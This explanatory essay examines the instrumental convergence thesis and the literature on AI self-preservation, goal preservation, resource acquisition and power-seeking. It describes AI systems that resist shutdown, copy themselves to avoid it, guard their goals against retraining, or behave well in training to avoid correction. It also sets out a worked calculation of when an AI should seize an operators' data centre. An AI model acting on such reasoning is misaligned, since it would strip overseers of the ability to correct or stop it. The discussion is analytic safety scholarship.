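# The Instrumental Convergence Thesis: What It Claims, in Which Versions, and What Follows

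## What does the instrumental convergence thesis say, and what does it not say?

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that goal-directed systems with very different ultimate aims have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate aims, such as continuing to exist and acquiring resources. In practice, the thesis is mostly about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave it its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. It has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how strong a version is true.

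Consider three AI systems. One has the goal of computing as many digits of pi as it can, another of making as many paperclips as it can, and the third of finding a cure for cancer. (The pi and paperclip systems are Bostrom's examples; the cancer system appears in Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.) These goals have almost nothing in common, but a system that is switched off can't pursue any of them. More computers would also help with all three. The pi system could compute more digits, the paperclip system could design faster machinery, and the cancer system could screen compounds by simulation before anybody synthesises them. So each system has a reason to stay running and a reason to obtain computers, although its designers gave it neither aim. These reasons follow from its goal and some ordinary facts about the world.

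The digits, the paperclips and the cure are final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Staying on and obtaining computers are instrumental goals, or subgoals, which an agent pursues because they help to achieve a final goal. A convergent instrumental goal is one that serves a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An agent here is any system that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system in roughly this way in *AGI-08 Talk*, regardless of whether it ran on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Saying that such a system "wants" digits is shorthand for this pattern of choice and does not imply that it has feelings.

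Actions rarely have certain results, so an agent also needs a way to choose under risk. The usual model is expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For an action with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability *p*:

expected utility = *p* × (utility of the first outcome) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of the second)

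An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the pi system values every digit equally and could compute 10 trillion of them this year, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will shut it down before it computes any. If it does nothing to prevent this, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 trillion digits. Suppose it could instead copy itself to a second site, which would use the computing time needed for 1 trillion digits and cut the chance of a complete shutdown to 5%. Copying itself has an expected utility of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.55 trillion digits, so the system makes the copy.

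The calculation for the paperclip system is the same, with paperclips in place of digits. For the cancer system, let a cure have a utility of 1 and no cure a utility of 0. If a full year of work gives it a 50% chance of success, and the time lost to copying lowers that to 45%, then not copying scores 0.40 and copying scores 0.4275, so it again makes the copy. But if copying meant 2 trillion fewer digits for the pi system, that option would score only 7.6 trillion, and the system would do better to skip the copy and accept the risk that its operators shut it down.

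Bostrom explains why a capable AI system might have a goal as odd as making paperclips with a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and he deliberately excludes moral wisdom. Someone who believes that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them can therefore still accept orthogonality, because a system might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps those truths. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

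Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. If it is true, a system's high intelligence does not guarantee that it will care about the things wise humans care about. The claim does not imply that engineers could easily give a system the goal they chose, and it does not tell us which goals real systems will have. That seems to leave an observer with very little basis for predicting what a system will do. Bostrom offers instrumental convergence as a partial remedy, because someone who cannot guess an agent's final goal may still be able to guess some of the means it will use.

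### Bostrom's statement, part by part

Bostrom argues that several "instrumental values" (his term here for instrumental goals) are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concludes from this that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom's word "several" implies a short list, and his has five entries, from self-preservation to resource acquisition. Each only has to raise the chances of achieving the goal. More computers, for example, can make finding a cure more likely even if it remains far from certain.

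Bostrom does not say how wide "a wide range" of final goals is, and his language shifts. The sentence before his formal statement refers to "almost any" intelligent agent and "almost any" final goal, which is a much stronger claim than "many" and "a wide range". In *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, proposes a sharper test that specifies what to count. The test covers every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a workable utility function, meaning a rule for scoring outcomes. A type of strategy counts as convergent if, for at least 90% of those programs, the best plan an agent could find would be of that type. Yudkowsky calls the threshold arbitrary, and nobody carries out the count, so the judgement that a strategy passes still rests on intuition.

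Yudkowsky also asks whether a strategy belongs to the best available plan, whereas Bostrom asks whether it would raise the chances of success. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would raise a traveller's chances of getting there, but no sensible traveller would pay that when another seller charges $400. A strategy can thus be better than nothing without being one that agents will tend to choose. Very general strategies, such as acquiring resources, do fairly well on Yudkowsky's test because it is hard to think of a better plan that involves acquiring none, while narrow ones, such as mining for resources with pickaxes, do badly.

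The thesis applies in "a wide range of situations", but not in all of them. Bostrom grants that investing in more resources may be a waste for an agent without efficient technology, and that rivals may already have taken everything within reach of an agent that starts late.

The word "implying" joins the claim about usefulness to the claim about conduct. Bostrom justifies this step by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, and so to act on them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims, calling them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and argues that the step from the first to the second needs its own defence. Recent authors often state only the claim about usefulness. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent instrumental goal as something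 useful for a wide range of final goals, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes the thesis as the view that a wide range of ends have common means. Two people who say they accept instrumental convergence may therefore be accepting different claims.

### From Minsky's example to Bostrom's name

Bostrom was not the first to notice the pattern. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the remark from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook.

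*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) extends the same story to the whole solar system and uses the term "convergent subgoals". Yudkowsky traced the disaster to a design mistake. People want a proof as a means to other things, and they want somebody to be there to read it. A designer who makes the proof the machine's only final goal leaves out that context. Yudkowsky did not think convergence was a "killer problem" for building a friendly AI. He also cautioned that a subgoal being convergent in general gives it no special force inside any particular system, a point later summaries often omit.

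Omohundro turned the example into a general argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, posted online in November 2007 for a 2008 conference, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a number of "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite illustration is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. A future in which someone has unplugged the robot contains no more wins and so has very low utility. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that the robot will therefore form the subgoal of preventing the unplugging. It could also use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

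Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced all this to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are off, then you should try to stay on. The "should" depends on two premises, one about the goal and one about the world. A critic can therefore resist the conclusion in a given case by finding a goal that staying on does not serve, or a world in which being switched off does not set back the agent's goal.

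Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering work and says that the underlying idea is the same. But he objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a human urge, which willpower can sometimes resist. We wouldn't say that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else people want. The new name removed the psychological connotation and changed the starting point from tendencies that systems have by default to means that would serve their goals.

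### Common misreadings

On the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine could seek survival or power as a means to some other goal. The word "drive" wrongly suggests that it would have to value them for their own sake. In Scientific American, Stuart Russell describes a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. It has an incentive to disable its own off switch because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. That incentive is neither innate nor something that people put there. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, seems to have had something like this misreading in mind when he told a New York University audience, as Inverse reported, that AI systems will not care about being switched off because they lack the human instinct for self-preservation. He is right that a machine need not have such an instinct, and Bostrom accepts that designers could build an agent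 that places no final value on its own survival. But the argument does not depend on instinct. Arbital compares the misreading to noticing that everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket and concluding that passengers must be the sort of people who enjoy buying tickets.

Since survival is valuable only as a means to the final goal, an agent should give it up whenever doing so serves the goal better, much as a chess program protects its pawns until a sacrifice leads to checkmate. A software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. Yudkowsky remarked in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that, for a generic goal system, another entity with the same goals would do just as well as the system itself, even if that entity had just arrived from the star Aldebaran.

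Hostility is not part of the thesis either. Omohundro compares his chess robot to a "paranoid human sociopath" and imagines it killing to protect itself, but he explains this by what its utility function leaves out: "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". The robot kills because staying on is useful to it, not out of ill will toward the roboticist. The same reasoning can favour good behaviour. In the mathematical model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, agents trade and cooperate as long as they gain more that way than by taking resources by force. Bostrom likewise thinks it might be possible to arrange matters so that a pi-calculating agent does best by promoting human welfare. He would not rely on this, because the agent would change its conduct as soon as it expected more digits from another course. Whether a real agent would ever expect to gain more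 from another course depends on its powers and alternatives, which the thesis does not cover.

Some goals also do not produce the usual subgoals. The clearest example is the goal of turning oneself off, which Omohundro calls "perverse" and regards as irrelevant to most real systems. Yudkowsky's "once-off" goals are less contrived. Once an agent achieves such a goal, no later event can undo it, and the agent has no further reason to keep existing. The cancer system might have a goal of this kind, if it only has to find the cure.

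Bostrom's example suggests that this exception is narrower than it sounds. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check, repeatedly, that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and acquiring resources to do so, as long as this uses up nothing it cares about and no other action has higher expected utility. This doesn't quite contradict Yudkowsky, whose agent stops because its goal is settled beyond doubt, whereas Bostrom's never becomes completely certain and has nothing better to do. Bostrom's agent would stop if each check carried a small penalty, or if it treated "almost certain" as good enough.

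The thesis is a claim about most goals, so exceptions of this kind do not refute it. For the same reason, we can't infer from it what an agent with a known goal will do. If you treasure a particular oak tree, you will not cut it down for timber. According to Arbital, it is irrelevant that most other goals you might have had would give you a reason to cut it down.

The thesis also cannot be used to predict particular actions. A person playing chess against a much stronger program cannot predict its next move, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this comparison to answer the objection that superintelligent systems would be inherently unpredictable. One might expect a system to seek more computing power without knowing whether it will buy machines, steal access to them or write more efficient code. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence could find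 methods that would not occur to a human observer, perhaps by exploiting undiscovered physical phenomena.

Finally, the thesis is not a forecast of what AI companies will build. Arbital treats it as a claim about possible agents: most designs would pursue the convergent strategies by default, so a developer who wants a system that does not pursue them has to build it that way on purpose. The thesis does not address how likely developers are to try or to succeed. Omohundro wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that giving machines goals in line with human values was extremely hard, though he had noticed that simple proposals tend to reproduce the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

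## Which subgoals are said to be convergent, and how do the published lists differ?

Writers on instrumental convergence have never agreed on one list of convergent subgoals. Omohundro alone published three lists between 2007 and 2013. Bostrom's 2012 list of five became the usual reference, and later authors have shortened it, added to it or replaced it with the single word "power". Survival and resource acquisition appear on every itemised list, but the other entries vary.

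*The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) names four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro expected creativity to produce new concepts, theorems and devices. His better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, omits creativity but includes self-improvement, rationality and the protection of the system's goals. In 2013 he sorted the drives into four groups. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), written for a machine-learning audience, names survival and three other examples. One of these, influence over other agents, had no entry of its own on the earlier lists. The table sets similar entries side by side.

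| Subgoal | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Bostrom, 2012 | Omohundro, 2013 | Ngo and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | Self-protection | Self-preservation | Self-protective drives, including replication | Survival |
| Keeping the same final goals | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity | Part of self-protection | Preserving existing goals |
| Keeping the measure of success honest | Preventing counterfeit utility | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
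| Thinking better | Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement drives | Not listed |
| Having consistent preferences and beliefs | Rationality | Not listed | Part of self-improvement | Not listed |
| Using better methods and tools | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection | Efficiency drives | Acquiring tools (with resources) |
| Getting more resources | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition drives | Acquiring resources (with tools) |
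| Influencing other agents | Not listed | Not listed | Mentioned under resource acquisition | Convincing other agents to do what it wants |

### Survival and the preservation of goals

Survival is said to be a convergent subgoal because an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal, as in the example of the unplugged chess robot. Bostrom restricts this argument to goals that extend some way into the future. Ngo and colleagues add that how long an agent has reason to survive depends on its goal. A robot that fetches coffee needs to survive only until it has delivered the cup, while a system whose goal covers decades has reason to keep itself going for decades.

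Omohundro's later list includes methods as well as aims. Omohundro argues that a system that needs to survive has reason to harden its hardware, store its data redundantly, spread itself over several sites, guard against intruders and make copies. Bostrom thinks an agent with exact duplicates may care little about any one of them, but Omohundro expects the copies to go on protecting themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the others'. Both could be right, depending on how well one copy can verify another's commitment. An agent that fully trusts another to pursue its goals may even have reason to sacrifice itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can take control.

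An agent will also do more for its present goals if it still has them later. Omohundro says the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. This argument covers only final goals, since agents revise their subgoals whenever they learn something relevant. Bostrom considers goal preservation even more fundamental than survival for software agents, because a program that can change bodies, swap memories and download skills may have little that persists except its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

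Even Bostrom allows more exceptions here than anywhere else on his list. If others can inspect an agent's goals, the agent may gain by changing them. Potential partners might refuse a deal with an agent they can't trust, and it could gain their trust by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting them check. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a more threatening version, in which an agent makes itself want revenge even when taking it would be self-damaging, and reveals this to its opponents as a deterrent. Others may prefer that the agent have different goals, which gives it a reason to oblige or frustrate them. Some agents might have final goals about their own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. And when part of a utility function takes up a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it.

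Omohundro describes the situations in which a system would want to change its goals as rare and artificial, but some of his own 2013 examples seem fairly ordinary. A system that has run out of money accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system accepts partly altered goals to avoid destruction. Signalling could also be common wherever AI systems bargain with parties who can read their goals. In most of these cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals better than keeping them would. The same means-end reasoning supports the rule that agents preserve their goals. To predict whether an AI will defend its goals, we would need to know who else can see them and what those parties can offer or threaten.

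### Better thinking

Omohundro argues that a system has reason to improve itself because finding a faster algorithm takes effort once and benefits the system for the rest of its existence. But a botched change that altered its goals would do damage for just as long, so he expects a system to study its own workings before modifying them. He also expects it to write out its goals explicitly, so that later versions can preserve them. He thinks designers could not stop a capable system from improving itself by locking it out of its own code, because it could build a separate program to do the forbidden computation.

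Bostrom's counterpart, cognitive enhancement, includes acquiring information. Suppose the cancer system must choose one of two compounds for a full trial, knows that exactly one works, and gives the first a 60% chance of being the right one. Without more information, it picks the first and has a 60% chance of success. A preliminary test that identifies the right compound would raise this to 100%, a gain of 40 percentage points. A test whose result could not change the choice would have no value. In the standard model, information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Bostrom points out that the model assumes that the agent places no final value on knowledge or ignorance and that other agents cannot see into its mind.

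An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own. Learning takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might also want to remain ignorant of something, either as a final goal or to make a commitment more credible. However, an agent with far-reaching goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly, since success might let it shape the whole future.

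Omohundro and Bostrom come closest to direct disagreement on rationality. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives around in circles. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, and he expects a self-improving system to remove even those that nobody exploits yet, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent.

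This reply does not apply to the Memphis case, because the traveller wastes fuel without any opponent. But it suggests that an agent has reason to fix an inconsistency only when the inconsistency does the agent more harm than fixing it would. Omohundro already concedes this in his proviso about expense. The two authors disagree mainly about how often the fix will be worthwhile.

Later lists omit the prevention of counterfeit utility more often than any other item. A chess robot presumably keeps an internal count of the games it has won. If its goal is to win games, it has reason to keep the count accurate, because a false count adds no wins, but if its goal is to maximize the count, it has reason to tamper with it. The item is therefore convergent only among agents whose goals concern the world outside their own memory, which may explain the omission. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental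 goals* (2025), which surveys the earlier literature, includes it again. The paper also lists "utility function preservation" and "goal content integrity" as two items, although Omohundro and Bostrom give essentially the same argument for both.

### Technology, resources and other agents

Bostrom uses "technology" to mean, at its simplest, more efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs that the agent values. This includes faster algorithms as well as better factories, so it covers most of what Omohundro calls efficiency and many of the inventions he had earlier put under creativity. Omohundro's version also has a rule that a system should keep moving resources between its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in any of them.

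A new technology can take more resources to obtain, learn and fit in with existing equipment than it is worth. It can also be bad for the agent. Handloom weavers, for example, may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, even though the looms made textile production more efficient. Bostrom concludes that a technology's value depends on the goals of a particular agent in a particular social setting. With that qualification, the item is hard to dispute but predicts much less, since hardly anyone would deny that agents want technology that is worth the resources it takes. He makes a firmer prediction about what he calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent without serious rivals. It would have reason to perfect whatever technology helped it reshape the world, though it might hold back if it had no use for a technology or feared that developing it would threaten its own stability.

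The case for acquiring resources depends on the same technology. If it is good enough, an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything, so more of them would help with almost any goal. Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to keep acquiring resources even if it had no social competitors and already had enough computers to run on. People accumulate wealth largely for status and other social reasons, which such a machine would lack, but it could still use extra resources for backups, defences and further calculation. Acquiring them would also take very little effort, since a single successful self-reproducing space probe could start the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to protect it.

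Bostrom grants that the argument is weaker for an agent that lacks such technology or whose rivals acquired it first. He adds that when an agent is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

Bostrom introduces both technology and resources partly through construction projects, but an agent whose final goal doesn't involve building anything can need them too. The pi system, for example, needs machines and electricity to compute. Additional resources help an agent only if it can convert them into progress toward its goal, and a system without access to factories or markets may have no way to do so.

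Rivals can also make an otherwise useless object worth having. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team received any for handling objects, but the hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside their room. The ramp had no obvious use for the hiders except that taking it kept it from the seekers. Carlsmith recognises that this is modest evidence about planning, because the world was very simple and it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

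Ngo and colleagues add getting other agents to do what the system wants, and they mention manipulation and coalitions. Omohundro had already mentioned trade, manipulation and theft, but as ways to get what others own. As a separate item, influence also covers others' decisions about the system itself. Ngo and colleagues argue that a system with undesirable long-term goals would have two reasons to behave well if it understood that it was in training. Its supervisors would be more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and training would be less likely to change its goals. For a system that people can monitor, retrain and switch off, influence over those people may matter more than raw materials. Bostrom's list omits influence, perhaps because he focuses on superintelligent agents, which might depend much less on anyone's cooperation.

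### Overlaps and omissions

Most of these subgoals are also means to one another. Resources can provide backups and defences, which help with survival, and computers, which help with thinking. Better thinking leads to better technology, which makes further resources easier to acquire and more useful. The number of items on a list therefore mostly reflects how its author grouped them. Because the subgoals overlap, an exception to one also tends to affect others. For example, an agent that cannot buy computers loses one route to better thinking, and therefore to better technology and more resources.

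Because of this, an author can shorten the list without changing the claim much. Thorstad quotes two short versions. Bales and colleagues mention acquiring resources, self-improvement and resisting shutdown, while Ngo and Bales mention survival, resource acquisition and technological development. Both leave out goal preservation, which is harder to include under the other items because an agent can survive and gain resources while its goals change. These are one-line summaries, though, so the omission may not be deliberate. Gallow includes goal preservation, under the name "desire preservation", but leaves out technology.

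Few of these authors present their lists as complete. Bostrom refers to "several" values and to categories in which one may find them, and Ngo and colleagues introduce their items as examples. Tarsney's list, which includes information and keeping one's options open, ends with "among others". Carlsmith suggests extending the list to the survival, goals and resources of other agents with sufficiently similar objectives, such as copies or later versions of the system. The LessWrong Wiki goes further than the authors it summarises by describing the items as probably the only values that most superintelligences would share. Bostrom's wording does not support that claim, and no one has offered a procedure for generating a complete list of convergent subgoals.

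An open-ended list is harder to refute. If one item turns out not to be convergent, the thesis can still be true as long as several others are, and its defenders can always propose new items. Critics do better to test the items one at a time. Gallow does this with Bostrom's list and finds support for goal preservation but not for the other four.

### Does "power" explain the list or rename it?

Carlsmith groups Bostrom's five subgoals together as things that promote an agent's power to achieve its objectives, and he writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". His loose working definition of power is the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Hadshar (2023) uses the same definition in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial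 Intelligence*, defines power mathematically as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and treats the claim that agents tend to seek power as one instance of Bostrom's thesis. A related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) connects power with keeping options open.

Tarsney shows how several items could follow from a single idea of this kind, that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. A destroyed agent can no longer affect the future. A surviving agent could usually produce roughly the same future by doing nothing, and it could also do other things, so survival normally gives it more power. Free information works similarly, because an informed agent can still act as if it were ignorant. Money, energy and computers raise the chances of success at many things, although Tarsney admits that treating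 them as useful for every end takes quite a bit of idealisation.

This change replaces three arguments with one and suggests further candidate subgoals, such as influence over other people. It also helps explain some of Bostrom's exceptions. For example, a late-starting agent has no reason to launch probes if its rivals have taken everything the probes could reach, because launching them would open up no new outcomes.

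Goal preservation is harder to classify as a form of power. If somebody turns a paperclip maximiser into a paperclip minimiser, the system keeps its computers and knowledge and can bring about the same range of outcomes, so by that measure it has lost no power. Tarsney's model does not settle the question, because it assumes that agents are certain their goals will stay the same. Carlsmith can include goal preservation because he means power to achieve the agent's own objectives, and the altered system no longer works toward the original ones. Another option is to count the altered system as a different agent, in which case the original has lost control over everything its successor does. Tarsney thinks one could argue that every plausible convergent subgoal either is a form of power or contributes to it, but does not make that argument.

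Defining power by the agent's own objectives can make the thesis trivial. Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney answers that a definition based on the range of available outcomes does not mention the agent's ends, so it takes a proof, though a short one, to show that such power is useful. The proof also implies that some agents would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position. But Tarsney grants that real choices rarely add to an agent's options without closing off others.

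The word "power" also suggests domination, which none of these definitions requires. A system that rewrites its search algorithm to run faster gains power in this sense without taking anything from anyone. Carlsmith says that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations. That seems right, at least for subgoals such as information and efficiency.

Carlsmith says both that power is useful almost by definition and that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim. These can both be true if the definition establishes only that widely useful things are worth having, and facts about the environment determine which things are widely useful. In the hide-and-seek game, they included ramps. In the wider world, Carlsmith suggests, they include money, computing power, energy, skilled labour and social influence. When he asks what sorts of power a system might seek, he answers with Bostrom's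 five items. Survival, information and resources are alike in that they give a system power, but the list is still needed, because someone who knows only that an AI will seek power still has to work out what would give it power in its surroundings.

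## Does the thesis say what would be useful, or what agents will do?

The published lists contain things that would help an agent if it had them. An agent might still not try to get them, because trying has downsides and can fail. Bostrom infers pursuit from usefulness in one sentence, with the word "implying", but these things could be useful even if agents don't pursue them.

Bostrom defends that step by arguing that more intelligent agents are better at recognising their instrumental reasons. This addresses only agents that overlook something useful. An agent can recognise that something would be useful and still have better options. Bostrom does weigh benefits against drawbacks when he discusses each item, but his general statement, which later authors usually quote, omits those qualifications.

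### Gallow's two claims and Thorstad's three

Gallow splits Bostrom's sentence into two theses about Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. The convergent instrumental value thesis is that power, technology, resources and so on would likely be valuable to Sia as means. The instrumental convergence thesis proper is that it will likely be rational for Sia to pursue them. Gallow finds the first thesis plausible for some of these items, but points out that we can't infer from it how Sia will behave. Anyone who argues that building Sia would probably end in disaster needs the second thesis.

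Gallow thinks the difference is easy to miss because of a common phrase. People argue that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources and conclude that it will probably try to gain them. The phrase could mean that resources would help the AI if it had them, or that trying to get them would be rational. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends an easy claim and then carries on as if they had defended a harder one.

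Thorstad similarly distinguishes Goal Realization, a claim about what would help achieve a wide range of goals, from Goal Pursuit, a claim about what a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue. He then adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that such agents would be likely to pursue some things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. To illustrate the difference in degree, he notes that most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Most people expect that they would fail to gain such control, but they also find ruling the world unappealing.

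Gallow's value thesis closely matches Goal Realization. His instrumental convergence thesis proper differs slightly from Goal Pursuit, because it concerns what would be rational, while Goal Pursuit concerns what agents would be likely to do. These differ for an agent that reasons badly, but they are the same for an ideally rational agent, which is what Gallow takes Sia to be.

| Claim | Gallow's name | Thorstad's name |
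|---|---|---|
| Having certain things would help with a wide range of goals | Convergent instrumental value thesis | Goal Realization |
| Trying to get them would probably be rational | Instrumental convergence thesis proper | No separate name |
| Many intelligent agents would be likely to try | Follows if the agents are ideally rational | Goal Pursuit |
| Many would be likely to try on a scale that would permanently disempower humanity | No separate name | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

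Authors who know the distinction can still blur it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts Gallow's split but restates his claim about rationality as one about what superintelligent agents will do.

Goal Pursuit could also be true for reasons unrelated to usefulness. If training gave many AI systems a liking for power for its own sake, they would pursue it even if it served none of their other goals. This matters when testing the thesis by observing behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses six tasks based on the classic convergent subgoals. A second AI model scores each of the tested system's answers from 0 to 1 for convergent reasoning, and the paper reports the share of answers on the convergent side of 0.5. A high share would be some evidence for Goal Pursuit, but it would not show why the system answered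 as it did. The paper also concludes that the philosophical criticisms do not remove the safety concern but change what its defenders have to establish empirically. That seems fair, because if usefulness does not guarantee pursuit, anyone who predicts pursuit needs evidence about what agents do.

### Reasons that other reasons can outweigh

If something would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent has a pro tanto reason to get it, which is a reason that other reasons can outweigh. To predict what the agent will do, we also have to know what counts against getting it.

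Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. He argues that, in general, it is rational to pursue something only if the benefits are large enough given what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to fail, how bad failure would be, and what else the agent could do instead.

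Thorstad's example removes most of those obstacles. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but he would not abandon them even for a great deal of money. The two examples call for different answers, because an easy and reliable way of becoming a billionaire might change Gallow's mind, while Thorstad declines even on the assumption that the robbery would succeed.

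A companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), makes the same point about survival. The usual argument starts from the premise that surviving would help with a wide range of goals, taken one at a time. But an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and humans could prefer that it shut down. Survival may serve one of these goals without serving the whole set. The argument therefore needs a premise about a wide range of sets of goals, and an account of how agents balance conflicting goals.

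A resource that is useful for nearly every goal can still set back at least one goal of most agents. Suppose an agent has ten final goals, and seizing the resource has a 90% chance of serving each goal and a 10% chance of harming it, independently of the others. The chance that it harms none of the ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The agent may still seize the resource, since a small harm to one goal may matter less than large gains for nine others. That depends on how the agent weights its goals, which Goal Realization does not specify.

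One could reply that an expected-utility maximiser has a single utility function, which already includes everything it cares about, weighted by how much it cares. If "final goal" means the whole utility function, the distinction between single goals and sets of goals disappears. I think this reading of the formal work is right, but it makes the pi and paperclip systems less helpful as examples, because each cares about only one thing and so has no scruples to weigh against the computers.

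Tarsney grants that if an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, we can never be certain that it will seek power. But if we know nothing about its basic preferences, it seems no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so it might still be more likely to choose the more powerful position. Whether this argument helps with a real system depends on whether we know that little about its preferences. People do not acquire their scruples at random, and neither would an AI that its developers had trained to have some. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

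### A worked example

Suppose the cancer system has a 60% chance of finding a cure with the computers it already has. With a second data centre, its chance would be 90%. The system does not own that data centre, and if it tries to take the centre over and fails, its operators will restrict it so heavily that its chance falls to 10%. Assume for now that finding the cure is its only goal.

The data centre is clearly useful, since having it would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. That is all that Goal Realization requires in this case. To decide whether to try, the system also needs the probability that the attempt succeeds, *q*:

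chance of a cure if it tries = *q* × 0.9 + (1 − *q*) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.8*q*

This is greater than 0.6 only if *q* is greater than 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. The threshold is above one half because failure would lower the chance of a cure by 50 percentage points, while success would raise it by only 30. If *q* were 0.5, trying to take over the data centre would lower the chance of a cure from 60% to 50%. If *q* were 0.8, trying would raise it to 74%, although the data centre is equally useful in both cases.

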